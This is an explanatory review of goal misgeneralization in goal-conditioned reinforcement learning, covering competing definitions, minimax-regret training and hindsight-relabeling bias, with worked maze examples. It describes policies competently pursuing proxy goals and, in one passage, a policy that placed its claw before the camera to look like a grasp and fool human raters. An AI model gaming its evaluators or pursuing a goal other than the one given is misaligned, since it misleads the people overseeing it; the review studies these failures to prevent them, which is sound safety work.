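# Goal misgeneralization in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning policies

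## Goal-conditioned policies and how they can pursue the wrong goal

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current situation and a goal as inputs and picks actions that should achieve the goal. A single policy can move a robot arm to any point on a table, or a simulated character to any square of a maze, depending on the goal a user enters. Researchers train these policies by reinforcement learning, and a well-trained one is usually reliable in conditions that resemble its training. Goal misgeneralization is one way it can fail in other conditions. The policy still moves skillfully, but it pursues something other than the goal it received, because the two went together in training.

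Three techniques are common in goal-conditioned training. Hindsight relabeling changes the goals in stored experience, a goal space defines how goals are described, and a distance-based reward function rewards the policy for getting closer to the goal. All three help determine what counts as reaching a goal, so any of them might cause a policy to learn the wrong goal, prevent this, or make no difference.

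### Reinforcement learning with a goal as input

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook formula for the return, G_t = Σ_k γ^k R_{t+k+1}, which is the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

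A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), has a family of reward functions, and therefore of tasks, where an ordinary policy has only one. For example, suppose a robot in a small maze can push a box but cannot pull it. The state s records the positions of the robot and the box, and the goal g names the square where the robot has to get the box. At the start of each episode (one run through the maze), the training program draws a goal, which then stays fixed. This is the commanded goal; Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, speak of "commanding" a goal when the agent acts toward it.

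To compute rewards, *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives every goal g a test f_g(s) that returns 1 if state s satisfies g and 0 if not. The paper also assumes a map m from states to goals such that each state s satisfies m(s), called the achieved goal. In the robot-arm tasks, it is the position of the object on the table, and in the maze it is the square under the box. The achieved goal does not include the robot's own position. The reward is −1 for each step that leaves the goal unsatisfied and 0 otherwise.

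Training maximizes the average return over a distribution of goals, E_{g∼p(g)}[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, g)]. The choice of distribution matters because a policy gets no direct feedback about goals outside it, or about combinations of goal and surroundings that never came up in training. Matthews and colleagues draw goals uniformly from a fixed set. For their pushing task, Andrychowicz and colleagues draw both the box's starting position and its target from the same 30-centimeter square of table.

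Successes under this yes-or-no reward are rare early in training. A robot that cannot yet push will almost never leave the box on the commanded square, so nearly every episode gives only −1s, which don't show what to do differently. Hindsight relabeling addresses this problem. If the command was square A and the box ended on square B, the program stores the episode a second time with B in place of A and recomputes the rewards, so the new copy counts as a success. The copy is still accurate about what the robot's actions do, because the command influences those actions but not the physics of the maze. In a toy task where the agent had to flip bits in an n-bit string to match a target, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard algorithm succeeded only up to n = 13 without relabeling and up to n = 50 with it. The method relies on a yes-or-no reward and, as Matthews and colleagues point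 out, on a function that assigns each state the unique goal it achieves.

A goal space is the set of descriptions that users use to state goals and training code uses to compare them. A designer can choose it by hand, as with the square under the box. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes a goal as g = φ(s_target), where φ may be chosen for a particular task or may be the identity, which makes the goal a complete state, including the robot. When the input is a camera image, engineers often train a network to compute φ. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), for example, describes a state by its temporal distance from every other state, meaning the number of steps it takes to reach it from there. This description should leave out features that don't affect movement, such as a flickering lamp. Much of this work assumes that a representation gives better control if it captures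 reachability more accurately. According to *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), earlier comparisons typically changed the learning procedure and the resulting representation together, so they could not separate the effects of the two. Some goals are not states. The benchmark of Matthews and colleagues has 512 goals such as "stand next to a tree", where many states satisfy one goal and one state can satisfy several.

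A distance-based reward is higher when the policy is closer to the goal. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a common form, in which training maximizes the expected value of −d(s, g) for some distance d, such as Euclidean distance. It also identifies the choice of goal space and of this reward as the main challenges of goal-conditioned learning. In the maze, a box just across a wall from its target is very close in a straight line but perhaps twenty steps away in temporal distance. A reward based on straight-line distance would therefore be high when the robot holds the box against the wall.

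### Competence, goals and rewards

Training never covers every situation a policy will meet. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those that come later. Wibowo and colleagues sort these shifts by which part of the interaction changed: the starting states, the observations, how the policy's choices become actions, how the environment responds, or the reward. The commanded goal fits best with the starting states, because the program draws both at the start of an episode. An unfamiliar command in a familiar maze is therefore also a distribution shift.

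After a shift, a policy can fail in two ways that success rates don't distinguish. In a capability failure, it no longer acts competently toward any goal. A robot might circle or jam itself in a corner, for example. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that induces nearly the same optimal behavior as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behavior in some new ones. If the target square was always beside a red lamp in training, "push the box to the commanded square" and "push the box to the lamp" earn identical rewards until somebody moves the lamp. The lamp is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in the training data although the task does not depend on it. Abdel Sadek and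 colleagues closely relate goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning in systems such as image classifiers, except that here the shortcut is a reward function and not merely a rule for choosing actions.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a policy that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. A better world model would probably help the policy act more competently in new surroundings. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the policy more efficient at pursuing the wrong goal.

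A wrongly specified reward is a different fault. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that human raters rewarded for grasping a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp and so earned reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish this fault from goal misgeneralization by how well the policy scores on the reward that trained it. The score is high when a policy exploits a bad reward and low when a policy misgeneralizes.

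For goal-conditioned policies, one can often check this directly, because r(s, g) is code that runs on any state, including states from the new conditions. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes a different criterion, which is whether the behavior was mainly caused by incorrect training rewards or by inductive biases (the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others). Rewards in the test environment cannot have caused the behavior, since no training takes place there. The two criteria agree about the lamp, but they can disagree when the goal space is learned. For example, a policy might learn from recorded demonstrations in which the robot always finishes beside the box, with a learned goal space that keeps only the robot's position. Every reward in that data is correct. In a new maze, the robot walks to the target without the box, and the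 reward code still reports success. This is a faulty reward under the first criterion but a failure to generalize under the essay's.

### Three definitions

Langosco and colleagues, who gave the first experimental demonstrations of the phenomenon, put "competently pursues" into mathematics by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ. Perhaps an agent with some reward function R produced it. Or perhaps a "device" did, a policy d that nothing has optimized toward an aim. With prior weights η over the possible reward functions and devices, the two explanations have the probabilities

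P_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and P_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and P_agent(τ) exceeds P_device(τ) on average over its trajectories in the new environment.

Langosco and colleagues computed both sums for a small gridworld, with one candidate reward function for each accessible square. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old location was classified as an agent with probability 0.9999, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.067. The comparison therefore identifies competent behavior, but the low test reward is needed to show that the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. The set-up suits goal-conditioned policies rather well because the candidate reward functions, one per square, form a goal space.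 The posterior over R shows which square is the most plausible goal of a trajectory, and one can compare that square with the commanded goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the probabilities and the restriction to reinforcement learning. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it perform the task well. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it performs that task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires but its behavior is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent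 a goal internally or to want anything. Their leading example is an agent that must visit colored spheres in the right order and has learned to follow an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization by skillfully following that partner through the obstacles and accumulating penalties.

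Starace's version starts from policies that receive a task as input. It takes a set of tasks C, a policy π_c for each commanded task c, and a metric M_c for how well a trajectory accomplishes c, for instance a success rate. A system that training has successfully taught to pursue c₁ misgeneralizes in a new setting if it there capably pursues another task c₂, which in symbols requires

E_{π_{c₁}}[M_{c₂}] > E_{π_{c₁}}[M_{c₁}].

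A policy meets this definition if it is told to do c₁ but scores higher on c₂. This is the easiest of the three definitions to apply to a goal-conditioned policy, because an experimenter can count successes on both tasks. The inequality alone is too weak, since an incompetent policy that achieves c₁ once and c₂ twice in a hundred tries would satisfy it. The definition therefore also requires the score on c₂ to be significantly higher than the scores on most other tasks in C. Overlapping goals can still produce false positives. A game agent commanded to craft a diamond pickaxe may stand next to a tree in every episode and finish the pickaxe in half of them, so it scores higher on standing next to a tree even though it has the right goal. The inequality is informative only when c₂ is neither a step toward c₁ nor something that happens anyway.

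The definitions differ on how to classify a policy that lacks the skill for the intended task. For example, if the maze had a slippery floor on which the robot could not control the box, the robot might leave the box and walk straight to the commanded square. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, since the reward is low and the walk is clearly goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because they added their capability condition to exclude such cases. Under Starace's definition, the answer depends on whether "robot on square A" belongs to C. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition is more useful for goal-conditioned policies, because new objects and new physics often leave a policy without the skill it needs.

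### Four ways to go wrong

A policy may ignore its command. If the target lay in the only dead end of every training maze, a policy could find the target from the layout and earn full reward without using g. In a maze with two dead ends, it may then push the box into the right-hand one whatever the command. All three definitions cover this case, provided the policy pushes the box competently and the robot could have pushed it into the other dead end. The failure depends on the command being predictable from the layout during training. If training had paired the same layout with many targets, a policy that ignored g would have earned little reward even in training, and the fault would be undertraining.

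A policy can also use the command but take the wrong feature from it. Suppose the command is a picture of the finished scene, and the robot stands beside the box in every training picture. Matching the robot's position is then almost the same as matching the box's position. If a new picture shows the box in one corner and the robot in another, a policy that learned to match the robot's position moves the robot to its pictured spot and leaves the box alone. This also fits all three definitions, as long as the training reward depended on the box. It is harder to notice than an ignored command because the behavior changes with each new picture, so the policy seems to be following the command.

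If the reward code had compared only the robot's position with the picture, the explanation for the same walk would be that the reward measured the wrong thing. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both distinguish this case from goal misgeneralization. Starace's inequality compares success metrics and does not involve the training reward, so it cannot rule out this case on its own. A bad reward may also fail to produce a competent policy. When Andrychowicz et al. tried simple distance-based rewards, training failed on all their tasks, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

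The fourth case, a target that cannot be reached, is open to dispute. Some agents generate intermediate targets while planning. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) calls a target feasible within τ steps if the policy has a nonzero probability of reaching it from the current state in that time. Some infeasible targets correspond to no possible state, like a box inside a wall. Others are possible states that cannot be reached from the current one. For example, once the robot has pushed the box into a corner, it cannot push it back out. An agent that cannot recognize infeasible targets may commit to them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the same line of work, calls this delusional planning and proposes a learned evaluator that rejects infeasible targets before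 the agent acts on them.

Persistent movement toward a wrong target that the policy cannot reach resembles goal misgeneralization, but none of the definitions, read literally, covers it. The gridworld calculation has reward functions only for accessible squares, and a reward for an unreachable square would be zero on every possible trajectory, so it could not explain one trajectory better than another. Shah and colleagues require a task that the policy performs well, and no policy can do well at reaching an unreachable target. In Starace's inequality, the score on c₂ is zero. One could give credit for approaching a target instead of reaching it, but then a robot that gets stuck on its way to a good target would also qualify. It seems better to treat infeasible targets as a separate kind of failure, and to speak of goal misgeneralization only when the policy could have reached the commanded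 goal but competently did something else that was achievable.

### Recording where the policy went

Any of the failures described so far could produce a success rate of 20 percent, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to record where the policy went instead. Brown and Young (2026) do this well in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They placed agents in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects, and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Frequent failure to reach either object points to lost capability. In their coin-collecting game, Langosco and colleagues likewise counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that missed the coin but finished the level. They also calculated how often an agent blind to the coin would run into it by accident,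 since some successes are luck.

Those agents received no commands. With a goal-conditioned policy, the experimenter can also change the goal g while holding the scene fixed.

| Failure | Where the policy ends up | Effect of a new command | Training reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command ignored | At one proxy goal | None | Low |
| Command read by the wrong feature | Where the wrong feature matches the command | Destination changes | Low |
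| Reward measured the wrong thing | Where the reward code reports success | Destination usually changes | High |
| Target out of reach | Often at an obstacle on the way | Recovery, if the new goal is reachable | Low |
| Capability failure | Nowhere in particular | No consistent effect | Low |

The record has to include information that the goal space leaves out. In the picture example, the achieved goal m(s) is the square under the box, and the box never moved. A log of achieved goals alone would make the robot look idle and suggest a capability failure, even though the robot had walked without error to its position in the picture.

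## Theory: when training leaves the intended goal ambiguous

A proxy goal rarely matches the intended goal in every training maze. The red lamp may stand away from the target in a few mazes, where a policy that pushes the box to the lamp earns no reward. Whether these mazes are enough to correct the policy depends on how common they are and on what the training procedure optimizes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out this dependence mathematically and then tested it in small grid worlds. Their policies receive no commands, but most of the argument also applies to policies that do.

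### Levels that distinguish two goals

A level θ is one configuration of the environment. In the paper's main example, it is a maze with a layout of walls, a starting square for a mouse and a square for a piece of cheese. The training program draws levels from a distribution Λ. The true goal is a reward function R that pays 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal R̃ pays 1 for reaching the top left corner. If V^R(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, then the regret of π is its shortfall from the best possible return in that level:

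G^R(π; θ) = max_{π′} V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing, because the mouse can run to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese. But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns zero true return.

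The constant C quantifies how badly a policy must perform. Langosco and colleagues required low reward in the new environment but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, did not formally define "low".

The distribution shift raises the probability of C-distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

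### Maximizing average reward

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training distribution. Real training runs stop short of the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that training produces some policy within ε of the best average return. Their first theorem applies to returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, training could produce a policy that, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than βC short of the best true return.

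The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal on every level, and on distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

Suppose that 2% of training mazes distinguish the goals and that the proxy policy loses 1 on each of them. Its average loss is 0.02, so a training run that stops within 0.05 of the best return can end with this policy. If 90% of the mazes in deployment distinguish the goals, the same policy loses 0.9 on average.

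Further training can help by reducing ε below 0.02, but if α is zero, even perfect optimization leaves the proxy policy in place. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind while studying how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge substantially elsewhere, and the training procedure is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in training, the procedure may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

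Both results show only that misgeneralization is possible. How likely it is depends on which policies networks tend to learn. Shah and colleagues had already described agents that learned to gather shields against monsters, although in training they sometimes earned reward for apples and never for shields. The training data contained the information needed to distinguish the goals, but an agent could do well without using it. When several goals fit the training data, some features also affect generalization more than others. Brown and Young's agents generalized more by an object's shape than by its color.

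Proxy goals can be simpler than the intended goal, which is one reason to expect them. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in a cheese maze without inner walls. The cheese was on a random square in a fraction α of episodes and in the corner in the rest. With α = 0.6, training typically went through three stages. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path, and only in the last stage went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly constant within each stage and fell sharply between them. The local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how finely the network's parameters must be tuned to produce a policy, averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages.

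Their theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which prefers a simpler policy with higher regret until the number of observed trajectories n reaches the point where

n / log n = δλ / δG.

Here δλ is the difference in complexity between the two policies and δG is the difference in their average regret. When few levels distinguish the policies, δG is small. If the share of these levels drops from 20% to 2%, δG falls by a factor of ten, and the learner needs more than ten times as many trajectories to abandon the proxy. Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely ordinary gradient-based training follows this ideal, but a run that had stopped in the middle stage would have produced a corner-seeking mouse.

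### Minimizing the largest regret

Minimax expected regret is a different training objective. It looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the distribution of levels that is worst for that policy:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ).

In practice, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. In the example above, the adversary can choose mazes that all distinguish the goals, even if such mazes were originally rare. The proxy policy then has a regret of 1, far above the 0.05 threshold, so it does not count as an approximate solution.

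The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return in deployment. This holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so regret there cannot exceed the worst-case regret. The minimum worst-case regret is zero, since a policy that observes the level can act optimally in each one. The proof does not depend on α or the proxy goal, so a designer does not have to guess the proxy in advance. A policy that lost 0.03 of return on each distinguishing level by pursuing a proxy would still pass a threshold of 0.05, but its average loss in deployment could never exceed 0.03.

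The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce any level that occurs in deployment, and the reward must be correct even in rare levels. The adversary must also find the true maximum; if it falls short by η, the bound grows from ε to ε + η. The policy must also observe everything about the level that matters. If two levels look the same but need different actions, no policy can be optimal in both, and some regret is irreducible. The bound then grows by the difference between the irreducible regret of the worst distribution and that of the deployment distribution. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how the adversary then keeps choosing levels where regret can fall no further, while learning stagnates on other levels. They propose a refined objective to address this.

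Training against the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, does not work because an adversary that minimizes return can choose unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the cheese maze, for most training distributions about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The policies did badly even where the two goals agreed. Unsolvable levels have zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret is not rewarded for choosing them.

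### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two objectives in mazes of 13 × 13 squares. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested each policy on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests.

Training to maximize average return used domain randomization, which draws every training level at random from a fixed distribution. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that this method needed to generalize correctly.

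| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 and 10 | 10% |

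Below these shares, the policies still did well on levels that didn't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and they competently pursued the proxy on levels that did, so the failures were goal misgeneralization rather than lost capability. In a different game, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough.

The threshold also depends on the network's input. In Cheese on a Dish, six input channels showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. When the experimenters used one channel for each, domain randomization became fairly robust even with a small share of distinguishing levels. Longer training helped a little. With a 0.1% share, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the level that most regret-based methods reached in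 200 million.

One regret-based method, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains only on those. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for instance by moving a wall or the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Each method calculated regret from either the exact best return, which a graph algorithm computed for each maze, or an estimate of it, the highest return seen so far in that level.

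In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, while domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust at every positive share tested in all three environments, down to one level in 100,000. The other methods failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because an adversary cannot replay a level it has never found. Some otherwise successful policies also did poorly when the cheese was in certain positions. With no distinguishing levels in the training distribution, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese to a random square.

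ACCEL with estimated regret failed most clearly in Keys and Chests, where it did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance in levels with only three chests, so the highest return seen so far was a poor estimate of the best possible return. The adversary therefore underestimated regret in the levels that mattered most.

The same problem can arise whenever a policy pursues its proxy too consistently. If the mouse always runs to the corner and never finds the cheese, the highest return and the latest return are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is close to 1. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels by "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. Learnability is also 0 for a policy that always fails. If the mouse finds the cheese by chance in one attempt out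 of ten, learnability rises to 0.09 and the estimated regret to about 0.9, ignoring discounting. Both scores therefore rely on the policy sometimes exploring away from the proxy goal.

Estimates of regret are often poor. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that the practical approximations in existing methods do not correlate with regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, still describe current approximations as failing to identify challenging levels. So although the second theorem is good evidence for the objective, it is much weaker evidence for any particular program that tries to optimize it.

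### Pairs of levels and commands

The definitions extend to goal-conditioned policies if training samples pairs (θ, g) of a level and a commanded goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues neither prove nor test this extension. The true reward is r(s, g), and a proxy goal is a reward that ignores g or depends on the wrong feature of it. A pair is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C of the return available for the commanded goal. Both theorems still hold, because a goal-conditioned policy observes g as well as the level. A policy that did not observe g would have irreducible regret in a maze with two possible targets.

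Suppose a maze has four dead ends, with a red lamp in one of them. If the command always names the dead end with the lamp, every pair is non-distinguishing, and a policy can earn full reward by pushing the box to the lamp. A command adds no information if it never varies or is predictable from the layout.

An ambiguous level becomes a distinguishing pair if the command names a different dead end in the same maze. If the program draws the command uniformly from the four dead ends, three quarters of the pairs are distinguishing, and the lamp policy loses 0.75 on average. Even if the program draws the command this way in only one episode out of ten and names the lamp's dead end in the rest, α is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, which is above the threshold of 0.05. Varying the command is therefore an easy way to rule out proxies that ignore it, although hindsight relabeling changes which commands the policy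 learns from.

Varied goal images alone do not rule out every proxy. If the robot stood beside the box in thousands of different goal images, a policy could still learn to match the robot's position instead of the box's. The training set needs images that show the robot and the box apart, and a hundred of these could help more than any number of images that show them together.

Random pairing can also produce impossible commands. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained policies on pairs of grid levels and tasks such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When they drew levels and tasks independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Policies trained with domain randomization solved almost none of the test problems, while those trained with regret-based methods did far better. When they restricted tasks to objects present in the level, 83.4% of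 pairs were solvable and domain randomization did about as well as the regret-based methods.

They did not test for goal misgeneralization, but their numbers are relevant to it. An unsolvable pair is non-distinguishing, since every policy gets zero return on it. If only 2.7% of pairs are solvable and success gives a return of at most 1, a policy that always fails is within 0.027 of the best average return. Training that stops within 0.05 of the best average return might then fail to produce a policy that is competent at any goal. Regret-based selection avoids the unsolvable pairs if the regret estimates are good enough.

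It also needs a correct reward for each pair. If a learned goal space leaves out the box, a robot that reaches the target without the box has zero measured regret, so the adversary is not rewarded for choosing the pairs that would expose the mistake.

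## Theory: what hindsight relabeling guarantees and where it misleads

Varied commands make it harder for a policy to ignore its goal. With hindsight relabeling, however, many of the training goals are simply outcomes that earlier attempts happened to reach. Training on these goals still gives correct estimates of each action's value if every action has a fixed result. When results are partly random, relabeling can make risky actions look reliable, because it records a failed attempt at one goal as a success at another.

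### The algorithm

Andrychowicz and colleagues repeat four steps throughout training:

1. Draw a starting state and a commanded goal g, and run the current policy for one episode with some random noise in its actions.
2. Store each step of the episode as (s, a, r, s′, g), where s′ is the next state and r is the reward for g.
3. For each step, choose one or more other goals g′, recompute the reward, and store further copies with g′ in place of g.
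4. Draw random batches from the store and use them to update the policy.

They compared four strategies for choosing g′. The "final" strategy uses the goal achieved at the end of the episode. The "future" strategy picks k random states from later in the same episode and uses the goals they achieve. The "episode" strategy picks k states from anywhere in the episode, and the "random" strategy picks them from everything seen in training so far. All strategies except "random" solved the pushing and pick-and-place tasks almost perfectly. Only "future", with k = 4 or 8, did so in a task where the arm had to hit a puck toward a target beyond its reach. Performance fell when k exceeded 8, because few of the stored copies still had their original goal. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) also found that "future" worked best, with at least twice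 the success rate of "final", and that "episode" worked worst.

The stored steps train a function Q(s, a, g), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible toward g. Each update moves Q(s, a, g) closer to the target

y = r(s′, g) + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′, g).

The policy then tends to choose actions with high Q. For a relabeled copy, g′ replaces g everywhere in the formula. If the box ended on square B, the last push gets the reward for reaching B, and the second term carries value from that reward back to earlier pushes.

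The policy might have acted differently if g′ had been the command, which, as Matthews and colleagues note, makes relabeled data off-policy. The update above can still use this data because it takes the recorded action as given and assumes the best available action from s′ onward.

### Deterministic environments

For the target to be right on average, s′ has to occur as often as it does in the environment itself, with probability P(s′ | s, a). Relabeling could distort these odds, since the label depends on what happened after the action. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that this cannot happen in a deterministic environment. There, s and a already determine s′, so the label carries no further information about it. On average, each update follows the gradient of

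½ ‖Q − TQ‖²,

where TQ is the correct target and the norm weights each combination of state, action and goal by its frequency in the relabeled data. Relabeling therefore changes how much attention each combination gets, but not the value that training moves it toward. With finitely many states, the only estimate that the updates leave unchanged on average is the true optimal value.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that its exploration tries every action. The proof also relies on the program keeping some of the original commands. These conditions ensure that every combination gets some weight. The box-pushing maze breaks the first condition, because a box in a corner stays there. The argument about s′ still holds in the maze, so no update aims at a wrong value, but some combinations may never come up in training, and the network then has to extrapolate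 to them.

In some cases relabeling should make goal misgeneralization less likely. Suppose every command names the dead end with the red lamp, but in 10% of episodes the box accidentally ends up in another dead end. If the program stores one relabeled copy for each original, 5% of the stored episodes show the box reaching a dead end without the lamp and have that dead end as their goal. A policy that always heads for the lamp would be wrong on these. As the policy improves, such accidents become rarer and relabeling adds fewer useful examples.

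Relabeling is less helpful when goals are pictures. A hindsight goal is then a frame from the episode, and after a push the robot is still beside the box in that frame. The theorem concerns values in the training environment, not how a network generalizes to unfamiliar pictures, so it does not rule out confusion between the robot's position and the box's.

### When outcomes depend on chance

Suppose a robot can reach g in two ways. It can jump across a gap, which takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.2, or take a three-step detour, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If the jump fails, the robot falls into a pit. Let the reward be 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. The jump is worth 0.20 and the detour 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73, so the robot should take the detour.

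Now suppose the program uses only achieved goals as labels. Out of 100 jumps, the 20 that succeed get the label g and the 80 that fail get the label "pit". Every jump labeled g is a success, so the estimated value of jumping is 1.0. The estimate for the detour is 0.9² = 0.81 for the same reason. The policy learns to jump and falls into the pit four times out of five. A reward of −1 per step also leads the policy to rank the jump above the detour. If the robot stays in the pit forever, the true values are −8 for the jump and −2.7 for the detour, but the estimates are 0 and −1.9.

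Storing one copy of each attempt with its original command and one with its achieved goal brings the failures back into the data. Suppose the command is g in every episode. Then 100 jumps produce 100 copies with g as the original command, of which 20 are successes, and 20 copies relabeled with g, all successes. The estimate for the jump is 40/120, or 0.33, and the estimate for the detour is 180/190 × 0.81, or 0.77. The order is correct again, but both estimates are still too high.

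More generally, let p be the true probability of success and c the number of copies with g as the command for every relabeled copy. The estimated probability is

p(1 + c) / (p + c),

which is 1 when c = 0 and approaches p only as c becomes very large. If training uses many goals, c can be small even when the program keeps half of the commands. Suppose g is the command in only 5% of episodes, and the robot tries both routes equally often whatever the command. Then c is 0.05, and the jump looks better again.

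| Training labels | Jump | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.20 | 0.73 | Detour |
| Achieved goals only | 1.00 | 0.81 | Jump |
| Half commands, always g | 0.33 | 0.77 | Detour |
| Half commands, g in 5% of episodes | 0.84 | 0.81 | Jump |

In this example the order reverses when c falls below about 0.065. With four relabeled copies for each original, g would have to be the command in about 26% of episodes to prevent the reversal.

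Blier and Ollivier give a more extreme counterexample. They add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there forever, and prove that relabeling overestimates this action's value for every goal and every state in which the agent is not yet frozen. Suppose there are 100 states, commands are uniformly random, and 80% of training labels are hindsight goals. With a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal and a discount of 0.9, the freeze action is worth 0.09 from any other state. If the agent tries it equally often under every command, the formula above gives an estimate of 7.2, which is more than the true value of walking reliably to a goal four steps away and staying there (6.6).

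Their experiments used a torus, where an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. Each action moved the agent along one axis, with random noise added. In four dimensions with the freeze action, relabeling failed, while the same kind of learning without relabeling succeeded. Relabeling did best in six dimensions without the freeze action, despite the noise, and learning without relabeling failed. Noise that affects all actions about equally can make the estimates too high without changing which action looks best, so randomness alone is not enough to mislead the policy.

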